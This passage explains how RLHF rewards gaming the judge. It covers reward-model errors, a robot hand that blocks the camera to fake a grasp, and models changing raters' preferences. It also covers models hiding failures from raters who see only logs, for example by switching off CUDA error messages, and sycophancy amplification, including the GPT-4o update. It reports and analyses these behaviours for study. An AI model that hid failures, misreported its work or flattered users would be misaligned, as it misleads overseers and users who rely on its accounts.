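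How far this goes depends on whether an answer that exploits the reward model would also fool a person. A reward model shares some errors with people and has others of its own. Similarly, some of the Deal or No Deal agent's habits worked on people, while others worked mainly on its frozen partner.

Anthropic's workers made a mistake in preferring the dead links, and a reward model trained on their choices can easily learn the same mistake. Bai and colleagues also describe a test question about how US presidential elections work. The reward models strongly preferred a fluent, detailed answer that gets the number of electors wrong over one that admits to not knowing and suggests a web search. Researchers had written both answers by hand, so the answers may have been unlike anything in the training data, but a hurried reader could easily make the same choice.

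A reward model can also exaggerate a human tendency. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small improvements to summaries, then checked how often people and reward models chose the improved version. People chose it 84.1% of the time overall and 76.4% of the time when the edit shortened the summary. The larger reward model chose it 82.8% and 62.6% of the time, respectively. Both were less likely to choose an improved summary if it was shorter, but the reward model's bias towards length was much stronger.

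Some errors come from the reward model alone. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to search for nonsense that reward models score highly. The main reward model they targeted had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. It gave GPT-5's answers an average score of 17.5, while the nonsense averaged 33.6 in one version of the experiment and 43.8 in another. In the second version, all 800 nonsense responses outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. When the prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, a jumble of programming terms and scraps of several languages scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

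No rater would prefer the jumble. The reward model does not give nonsense high scores in general, since random strings averaged −3.4 and none beat GPT-5. The search ran without the drift penalty that RLHF normally applies, and the starting model would almost never produce such text, so an ordinary training run would probably not produce it either. But the result shows that a policy can get a very high score without writing anything that would please or persuade a person.

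Meta's experiment may have produced errors of both kinds. Real users left more hearts, so the warmer tone seems to have pleased them as well as raising the reward model's scores. The goodbyes look more like an error in the reward model. It had learned that hearts often come with farewells, and the most heavily trained version of the chatbot kept saying "bye" to users who showed no sign of leaving. Han and colleagues do not report how many of the extra hearts came from the goodbyes.

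Developers can find many of a reward model's own errors by collecting new human judgments. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers judge summaries from policies that had optimized an early reward model to different degrees. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavy optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preferences. Bai and colleagues looked for such errors without new human judgments. They split their existing data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one model to train a policy and the other to check it. The two models' scores stayed close for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy was exploiting quirks of that particular reward model.

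Neither check reliably catches errors that the raters also make. A reward model trained on the other half of the data may have learned the same preference for answers with dead links, and a new group of raters may share it, so someone has to click on the links to catch the error.

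## When influencing the judge raises the reward

In 2017, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* described a simulated robot that had to grasp an object while human evaluators judged its attempts through a camera. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp the object. OpenAI solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

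A rule that checked whether the hand was holding the object would have given the robot no reward for this trick. The trick worked because it changed what the evaluators believed had happened. A system that talks to its judge may also be able to change what she wants. She could then approve of something she would have rejected earlier, even if she knows exactly what happened.

### A judge whose preferences change

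In reinforcement learning, the states, actions, transition function and single reward function of a problem together make up a Markov decision process. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend this to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. They add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates an action, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function, so the same action can be worth different amounts to the same person at different times. The transition function becomes

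T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

where s is the current state, a is the action, and s′ and θ′ are the next state and the next cognitive state. An action can therefore change the person who judges it as well as the world around her.

A game such as Go is the special case with only one reward function, which determines which policies are best. With several reward functions, there may be no policy that is best under all of them. Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous.

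In their main example, an AI system either shows a man called Bob conspiracy theories or does nothing at each step. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and a step without them returns him to normal. In his normal state, Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at +10. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates being shown them at +100 and being left alone at −100.

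Suppose that Bob rates each step as he feels at the time. If the system always shows him conspiracy theories, it gets −100 for the first step and +100 for every step after that. Over H steps, its total is

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200

compared with 10H for always leaving him alone.

| Steps | Always leave Bob alone | Always show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
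| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |

The first exposure earns the system 110 points less than leaving Bob alone, and each later one earns it 90 more, so influencing him gives a higher total reward from the third step on. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which the change in the person is permanent. If her average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, then influencing her is the best policy over a long enough period, however much reward is lost at first.

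### Which Bob should do the scoring

The normal Bob would object to this outcome. One possible remedy is to let him score every step, including those after his conversion. The table compares the possibilities over three steps.

| Who scores all three steps | Always leave Bob alone | Always show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step, starting out normal | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he was at the start, if he was normal | 30 | −300 |
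| Bob as he was at the start, if he was already converted | −300 | 300 |
| Bob as he is at the end, starting out normal | 30 | 300 |

Recommender systems that learn from clicks are close to the case in the first row, because each click depends on what the user is like at that moment. Such a system can get more reward by changing the user into someone who clicks more.

Scoring outcomes by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out normal, but if he starts out converted, the system keeps him that way. If he recovered, it would convert him again against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also imagine a therapy chatbot whose developers learn a reward model from the feedback of a user, Charlie, and then train the chatbot on long simulated conversations. If Charlie approved of unhealthy thought patterns when he gave feedback, the chatbot learns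 to encourage them, even if he would have come to question them later. Collecting new feedback periodically may not help, because someone the system has kept in the same state may repeat the same preferences.

Serving the initial self can also lead a person into a life he will dislike. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves that ambition persuades him to write poetry and keeps him at it, although he now rates every step at −10.

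Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF, including InstructGPT's, to scoring by the final self, because a rater judges complete responses after any effect they have had on her. Under this standard, influence can raise the reward in a single step, since the converted Bob gives his own conversion +100 and the normal Bob gives being left alone only +10. They suggest that this helps explain why models flatter raters, sound authoritative or hide information. The comparison is loose, because a contractor who reads two summaries of a Reddit post is unlikely to change her values. It fits better when the response argues for something, or when a rater has talked to the model for some time before she chooses.

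Developers can treat Bob's cognitive state as part of the state of the world and use one reward function that depends on it, but someone still has to decide how much reward each combination of state and action earns. If the developers let Bob's current cognitive state determine those rewards, the result is the same as the case in the first row of the table.

Another possible remedy is to shorten the period over which the system maximizes reward. Maximizing reward one step at a time gives the system no incentive to convert Bob if he rates each step as he feels at the time. But some influence works immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which earns a high reward at once but lowers later rewards because users lose faith in the recommendations. A system that maximizes only the immediate reward therefore chooses clickbait. Maximizing reward over a longer period leads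 it to avoid clickbait, which is partly why YouTube explored longer periods. Similarly, RLHF that treats each response as a separate episode gives the policy no reward for slowly changing a user over many turns, but it can still reward anything that wins the rater over by the time she finishes reading.

### A judge who sees only part of what happened

The evaluators who watched the robot hand still wanted it to grasp the object, but they could not tell that it hadn't. A chatbot's rater can be in the same position when the chatbot works with files, websites or programs that she doesn't see.

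Say that a model has failed at part of a task. (The numbers here are invented for illustration.) If it admits the failure, the rater gives it 2. If it hides the failure, she gives it 5 when she doesn't notice and 1 when she does. If she notices with probability d, hiding earns an average of

5(1 − d) + 1d = 5 − 4d

which is more than 2 whenever d is below 75%. A rater who catches two hidden failures out of three is therefore still rewarding the model for hiding them. The developers could improve her chances of noticing, or they could have her rate honest admissions more generously. If an admission earned 4, hiding would pay only when d was below 25%.

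Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse the general case. The policy sees the full sequence of states s. The rater sees only observations O(s), such as a log file, and forms a belief B about which sequences could have produced them. If G(s) is the true total reward for a sequence, RLHF learns

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

where the sum runs over every sequence s′ that the rater considers possible. The policy is therefore optimized on what the rater believes occurred. Two sequences that look the same to her get the same score, however different their true rewards are.

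Her estimate can be too high or too low. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which she overestimates a policy's results, counting zero whenever she doesn't overestimate, and let E⁻ be the same for underestimates. Let J be the policy's average true reward and J_obs the average reward she believes it earned. Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure, both relative to a policy that is truly best:

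- A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs. It looks better to the rater and makes her overestimate it more.
- A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower E⁻ and a lower J. It corrects her underestimates, but does so at the expense of the task.

Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, illustrated both in a podcast interview with Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, using the example of a child who has to clean the house but would rather be playing. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Carrying the broom through the living room on every trip, so his parents see him working while they try to watch television, is overjustification. The child presumably knows what he is doing, but Emmons stressed that the definitions don't require an AI system to intend anything or to understand what people believe. It only has to learn by trial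 and error that certain behaviour gets better ratings, as the robot hand did.

Lang and colleagues prove that these two failures cover every case of the following kind. Take a policy that is best according to RLHF but not truly best, and another that is truly best but not best according to RLHF. The first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the second. The theorem follows from the definitions, because every policy satisfies

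J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Compared with the truly best policy, the RLHF policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Its E⁺ must therefore be higher, its E⁻ lower, or both. A higher E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is called deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with the lower J is called overjustification.

The theorem assumes that the same state always produces the same observation, that RLHF has unlimited comparisons, and that training finds the best policy for the learned reward. It also assumes that the rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the rewards she expects. Lang and colleagues consider this model of the rater optimistic, since real people are less consistent. The rater's preferences stay fixed, unlike Bob's. Finally, the theorem assumes that what she observes depends only on the state of the environment and not directly on the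 policy's actions. This fits chatbots less well, because it leaves out a model that tells her the job went well.

### Trusting and suspicious raters

In one of the paper's examples, a model installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The rater sees only the log. Installing the drivers is worth 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The model can also turn off error messages during the CUDA installation, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. The rater dislikes hidden failures more than visible ones, but the paper doesn't specify the size of the extra penalty. If it is 5, the drivers plus a hidden failure are worth 1 − 5 − 5 = −9.

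A log that mentions only the drivers could mean that CUDA failed and the model hid it, or that the model stopped after the drivers, which is worth 1. A rater who thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure values this log at

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1

while a log with a visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. If the installation is likely enough to succeed to be worth trying, RLHF then trains the model to switch the error messages off. The rater sees −1 when the true value is −9, which is deceptive inflation. If she thinks the chance of a hidden failure is 60%, the silent log is worth −5 to her and the model does better to let its failures show. With these numbers, the switch comes at 50%.

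But a suspicious rater can cause the opposite problem, called overjustification. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 20% of the time. An attempt is then worth 1 + 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −1 on average, so the model should install the drivers and stop, for a reward of 1. However, stopping leaves a silent log, which the suspicious rater values at −5. RLHF therefore trains the model to attempt the CUDA installation, which will probably fail, so that the log shows what happened.

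In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. A trusting rater assumes from the silence that the software is there, so the model learns not to install it. If the rater is suspicious, the model learns to produce a long, detailed log that she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues tested both examples with simulated raters. The model's behaviour changed exactly where the theory predicted in the CUDA example, and almost always where it predicted in the silent installation example. These results support the calculations, but they don't show how suspicious real raters are or how they read logs.

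Emmons told Filan that neither problem would arise if the rater always knew how well the model had done. Even a rater who reasons well may not know this. If a robot works in a room without a camera, she can estimate the odds of each outcome correctly and still not know which one happened. Filan added that the rater's beliefs also have to match a policy that her own ratings help to create. If she thinks deception is very unlikely, training may produce a deceptive model. If she thinks it is likely, she may get an honest model that wastes effort proving its honesty.

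Developers could try to make RLHF account for what the rater could see when it infers what she wants. Lang and colleagues ran four tests of this, again with simulated raters. The modified method found the truly best policy in three of them, once apparently by luck, while ordinary RLHF never did. It failed in the CUDA example, where a successful installation looks the same whether or not the model has switched off error messages, so no number of comparisons can reveal whether the rater values the two cases differently. The method also requires developers to know what the rater believes when she reads a log, which they ordinarily don't.

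### Influence that people want

People often want an AI system to change them. A student who asks a chatbot to explain statistics hopes to come away with different beliefs, and a therapy chatbot that had no effect on its users would be useless. Rewarding a system for changing people is therefore not always a fault.

Carroll and colleagues raise this difficulty with a second example. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100. A nudge gives her energy, after which she rates nudges at +100 and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. All the numbers are the same as in Bob's case. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana, and few would want the other system to convert Bob. A rule that considers only the states, actions, probabilities and rewards can't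 give both answers, because it can't distinguish the two cases.

The difference must lie elsewhere, and people disagree about where. It may depend on whether the person knows the system is trying to influence her. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) observes that people are generally aware when someone is trying to persuade them, while many definitions of manipulation require it to be at least partly hidden. But hidden influence is not always harmful. When a country registers people as organ donors unless they opt out, many more people are registered, partly because changing the default takes effort. Some would call this beneficial manipulation, while others would object that it bypasses people's judgement.

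Carroll, Foote and colleagues also consider allowing influence only when every version of the person would prefer it to the system doing nothing. This rule would permit a lesson that a student welcomes both before and after it. But the system would have to leave Bob and Diana alone, because one version of each objects to anything else. The researchers compare eight objectives in all, and find that each either permits influence that seems wrong in some example or is too cautious to be much use.

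So the objection is right that the formalism doesn't determine which influence is wrong, but the incentive remains. Training on these numbers alone rewards converting Bob for the same reason it rewards nudging Diana. It will distinguish between them only if someone adds information that the ratings leave out.

### From incentive to behaviour

A trained model may not manipulate people even when manipulation would earn a high reward. Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe a common way to look for incentives by drawing a diagram of what affects what in the training setup. If a path leads from the model's actions through a person's beliefs or preferences to its reward, the model has an incentive to influence those beliefs or preferences. But the path shows only that influence could raise the reward. The model may not learn to use that influence, because it has too little data, training or capacity,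 or because it settles on a strategy that small changes can't improve.

Reinforcement learning strengthens responses that the policy produces, so the policy has to produce a manipulative response before training can reinforce it. Suppose the starting model gives such a response with a probability of one in a million, and the reward model would score it 2 points higher than the usual answer. If the drift penalty β is 0.2, the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of the manipulative response by exp(2/0.2), or about 22,000, and gives it about 2% of the time. But if training samples only 100,000 responses, there is about a 90% chance that the manipulative response never appears, in which case the reward model never scores it and the incentive has no direct effect. Training might still reach it gradually if milder versions are more common and also score well.

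Training also has to credit the action that led to the reward. A system that shows Bob conspiracy theories once gets −100, and has to do it twice more before the total is better than leaving him alone. If it never tries three in a row, it learns only that the first exposure lowers its reward. Even if it does, the later rewards don't count in favour of the first exposure when developers train on each step separately, as they often do with chatbot conversations. Hiding a failure in a single response is easier to learn because the high rating comes immediately.

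Language models start by imitating human writing, which contains plenty of flattery, persuasion and concealment. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that a model can pick up manipulative habits from such text even if nobody rewards them. These habits are already among the responses sampled when reinforcement learning begins, so the model doesn't have to discover every trick by chance. Whether training strengthens them depends on how they score against the model's other responses. For agreement with the user, researchers can estimate this before training from the covariance between agreement and reward. Hiding mistakes can also raise the reward, as it did in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment.

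## Training that rewards agreement and flattery

In an example from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), a user asks a chatbot whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and adds that he thinks it can but isn't sure. The belief is false, so agreeing with him would be sycophancy. The paper shows when RLHF makes such agreement more common and what determines the size of the change.

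### How a slight preference grows

Suppose that the starting model agrees with a false belief in 30% of its answers and corrects it in the other 70%. To keep the arithmetic simple, let all agreeing answers earn one reward and all correcting answers another. Raters choose the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model then learns to score agreement higher by

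log(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

The policy that maximizes the RLHF objective weights each answer's starting probability by exp(k·r), where k = 1/β is the optimization strength. Training therefore multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.41k), or 1.5 to the power k. At k = 5, that factor is about 7.6, and agreement rises from 30% to about 76%. If raters chose the agreeing answer only 40% of the time, the same training would reduce agreement to about 5%.

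| Raters choose agreement | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 22% | 5% | under 1% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 55% | 34% | 54% | 76% |
| 60% | 39% | 76% | 96% |

Training amplifies the raters' preference. Raters who favor agreement over correction 60 to 40, or odds of 1.5, still choose the correction two times in five. But training multiplies the policy's odds of agreeing by 1.5^5, or about 7.6, at k = 5 and by 1.5^10, or about 58, at k = 10.

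Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Then

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, exp(k·r)) / E[exp(k·r)]

where the covariance and the average are both taken over the starting model's answers. The covariance is positive when agreeing answers tend to have above-average values of exp(k·r). The theorem holds for any measurable feature of an answer, so A could equally stand for saying "bye". Because A is either 0 or 1, the formula can also be written as

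change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

where p is the starting rate of agreement, m₁ is the average of exp(k·r) among agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average among correcting ones. In the example, with the reward for correcting set to zero, this gives 0.3 × 0.7 × 6.59 / 2.98, or about 0.46, which takes agreement from 0.30 to 0.76.

### When answers of the same kind earn different rewards

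Real agreeing answers vary, and so do their scores. When optimization is weak, only the averages matter:

change ≈ k · p(1 − p) · (mean reward for agreeing − mean reward for correcting)

Shapira and colleagues call the difference in the last bracket the mean reward gap. They trace it back to the raters through mixed pairs, which are comparisons between one agreeing and one correcting answer. If P is the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer in such a pair, the mixed-pair bias statistic is

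B = average of log(P / (1 − P)) over all mixed pairs

B equals the mean reward gap if the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula. Otherwise, a positive B still guarantees a positive gap if B is large enough compared with the reward model's errors on mixed pairs.

B is an average of log-odds, so a few heavy defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. Say that 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% grovel so badly that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement still wins about 54% of mixed pairs, but B is

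0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60) ≈ −0.09

Very weak optimization would therefore make the model slightly less sycophantic. But at k = 5, the policy has almost stopped producing the grovelling answers and produces the smoother ones far more often, so agreement rises from 30% to about 75%. Shapira and colleagues construct similar cases, including one in which a few very highly scored corrections produce the opposite reversal. A developer who measures the effect of light training may therefore wrongly predict whether heavy training will make the model more or less sycophantic.

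### Do raters prefer agreement?

The earlier evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data using 23 features, such as whether a response was truthful or matched the user's beliefs, and then used these features to predict which response the rater had chosen. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and truthfulness also improved a response's chances. If raters chose agreement 56% of the time, a lean of six points, the 30% in the worked example would rise to about 59% at k = 5.

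Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, studied the same Anthropic data, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, the five-country dataset by Zhang, Milli and colleagues. They used a language model to grade how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In many pairs, the two responses agreed with the user equally. When they differed, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third.

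These figures include claims that were true, and raters should prefer agreement with those. The datasets differ on invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where agreement is a fault. Bhattacharjee and colleagues subtracted the share of pairs in which raters preferred the less agreeable response from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one. The difference was +23.4% for Chatbot Arena, +3.4% for Anthropic's data and −2.3% for Community Alignment. They conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter because raters generally like agreement.

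This weakens the case against raters more than the case against RLHF. A reward model trained mostly on true claims may learn that agreement is good in general and score it highly even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train any models on the human comparisons to test it.

Raters can also favour a sycophantic answer without sharing the user's belief or wanting to please anyone. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote persuasive answers endorsing them, each the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these answers above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who had no internet access and had not written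 the prompts also usually chose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

### Measuring the tilt in reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's doubtful suggestion or a challenge such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses under instructions to support the user's stance and 64 under instructions to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the responses. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

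So the reward favoured correction on most prompts, and the theorem predicts that training would make the model less sycophantic on those prompts. The estimate is also rough, because the two sets of instructions may have produced different styles as well as different opinions. A reward model that scores an encouraging tone highly would then appear to favour agreement. At least one prompt, which asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, also contains no obvious error to correct.

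Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, so a larger N means stronger optimization. The share of sycophantic answers rose with N on prompts where the reward had tilted towards agreement, and fell on the other prompts. Both tests used the same reward model, so some agreement between their results is unsurprising. But the answers in the second test came from a different model that had no instructions to agree or correct, so the tilt carried over to answers given without such instructions.

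A small difference in scores also affects best-of-N more than RLHF with a drift penalty, because best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores. Suppose every agreeing answer scored slightly higher than every correction. With eight attempts, a model that agrees 30% of the time would then return an agreeing answer 94% of the time, because only one of the attempts has to agree.

Sharma and colleagues had earlier found mixed effects when they optimized against Claude 2's reward model. Best-of-N sampling made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake, such as attributing a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to give warmer feedback on arguments the user said they liked. The theorem would predict mixed results if the reward favors agreement on some kinds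 of prompt and discourages it on others.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied how rewarding certain values affects sycophancy, using a language model as the judge. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude write two scoring guides for each, one that rewarded the value and one that rewarded its opposite. The request to Claude didn't mention sycophancy, but in the guide for social harmony, Claude told the judge to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model on each guide. After 10 steps, the models rewarded for the values agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than those rewarded for the opposites. The gap grew to 1.1 points after 250 steps and 3.0 after 1,000, when the rates were 39.9% and 36.9%.

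The growth in sycophancy fits the theory, but it is far smaller than the jump from 30% to 76% in the worked example, even though the researchers chose the values to increase sycophancy. Guides for 20 randomly chosen values moved sycophancy in both directions. The worked example assumes that every agreeing answer has the same advantage and that training reaches the exact optimum, and neither assumption holds for a real model after 1,000 steps.

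### Models that agree before RLHF

One objection to blaming RLHF for sycophancy is that models are sycophantic before it begins. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 at the start of reinforcement learning and concluded that earlier training, which includes imitating internet text, probably contributed.

The theorem is compatible with this, because it concerns how much RLHF changes the rate of agreement and takes the starting rate as given. No reward, however biased, can change the rate if the starting model always agrees or always corrects the user, because the factor p(1 − p) is then zero. The bias also has little effect on a model that knows the answer and corrects the user almost every time, though strong optimization can still make rare agreement common. With raters who choose agreement 60% of the time, a model that starts at 1% agreement reaches 7% at k = 5 and 37% at k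 = 10.

The objection does mean that a sycophantic chatbot is not in itself evidence of a biased reward. If it agrees with false beliefs 40% of the time, RLHF may have raised the rate from 20% or lowered it from 60%, and we can find out only by comparing it with the starting model. Shapira and colleagues made this comparison for one public model and found it more sycophantic after RLHF. Sharma and colleagues add that if the reward model had strongly penalized sycophancy, training should have removed it from Claude 2, but Claude 2 was still sycophantic.

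### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

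Invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores agreement with a false belief 0.5 lower than correction, while the users' thumbs score it 1.0 higher. With the primary signal alone, the worked example's 30% falls to about 3% at k = 5. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the gap becomes

0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 1.0 = +0.1

and agreement rises to about 41%. The primary signal still opposes sycophancy, but the total reward now favours it.

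In its early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes, including training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but may together have made the model more sycophantic. It has published no experiment that separates their effects.

The results of OpenAI's standard evaluations before release looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users had responded well. The trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it measured user approval, which training had already rewarded the model for getting. By contrast, if AlphaGo had picked up a bad habit from self-play, a different strong player could have exposed it by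 beating the program.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode, says OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. It did not announce an end to training on user ratings. Long-term satisfaction is also judged by the user, and someone whose views the model has changed, like the converted Bob, may be satisfied.

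Sycophancy varies widely between models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including older ones such as GPT-4o and newer ones such as Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.2, on messages written to invite sycophancy. Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate in every model, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21 in GPT-4o Mini. In ordinary use, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which Willison quotes on his blog, reports sycophantic behaviour in 9% of guidance conversations, rising to 25% for those about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. An automatic classifier made these judgments, and conversations about spirituality offer few facts to check them against.

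### What users reward

Flattery might not raise a model's ratings if users recognized it, and some do. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT and found people complaining that its praise had become meaningless because it would validate any position. Others valued the validation, and some said it helped their mental health.

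Experiments suggest that, on average, users reward agreeable models up to a point. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, three instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic and one given no such instructions. They first tested all four on factual questions while a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. Two hundred people then each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions.

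| Version | Correct after pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 0 | 0 |
| No instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

On five-point scales, people liked the objective version least and trusted it less than the ordinary model without instructions. But they rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary model, which already agreed with users' stated views more than 70% of the time. If ratings like these were the reward, training would push an objective model towards the ordinary one and then do little to make it more sycophantic.

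The instructions changed tone and agreement together, so the study can't show whether people disliked being contradicted or disliked the objective version's tone. If tone is the problem, developers could keep the corrections but deliver them more warmly, and the ratings would no longer conflict with accuracy. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

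The effect of sycophancy on users is less clear. Naveed and Fain found that people changed their opinions in roughly 37% of discussions, whichever version they talked to. In a second study with 198 people, the versions' feedback on draft emails led to final drafts of similar quality. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found stronger effects when people discussed personal conflicts. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more confident that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet people preferred such models and trusted them more. A personal conflict gives a model more opportunity to flatter the user than a complaint to customer service about headphones, which was one of Naveed and Fain's writing tasks.

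### Penalizing agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward so that RLHF can't make a model more sycophantic than it was at the start. Of all the policies that meet this condition, they look for the one closest, in KL divergence, to the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce. They prove that there is exactly one, and that developers can get it by running RLHF with the reward

r − λA

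on prompts that express a false belief. The penalty λ is zero if training would not have increased agreement, and otherwise

λ = log(m₁ / m₀) / k

In the worked example this is log(7.59)/5, or about 0.41, which is exactly the advantage that the raters gave to agreement. Agreement then stays at 30%, so the penalty doesn't remove any sycophancy the model learned from imitation. It also doesn't affect the reward's other distinctions, so a clear correction keeps its advantage over a muddled one. Calculating λ separately for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value that prevents agreement from increasing on average.

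They have not trained a model this way, but they point to Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who read a signal of agreement from a model's internal activations and subtracted it from the reward. Papadatos and Freedman found that best-of-N sampling then produced less sycophantic answers. No one has yet tested whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

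The method depends on detecting agreement, even when an answer only hedges or leaves out inconvenient facts. Developers also need a way to tell whether the user's belief is false, because penalizing all agreement would teach the model to contradict people who are right. This is easy for questions with known answers, but in those cases developers could reward correctness directly.

A slightly inaccurate detector can do worse than its error rate suggests. Suppose it misses the tenth of agreeing answers in the worked example that endorse the false belief softly. These make up 3% of the starting model's answers, and they keep their full advantage because they escape the penalty. At k = 5, training raises them to about 19% of all answers and total agreement to about 42%. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built matched the majority of human labels on 92% of test items, but no model had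 been trained to get past it.

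## Misleading raters and manipulating users

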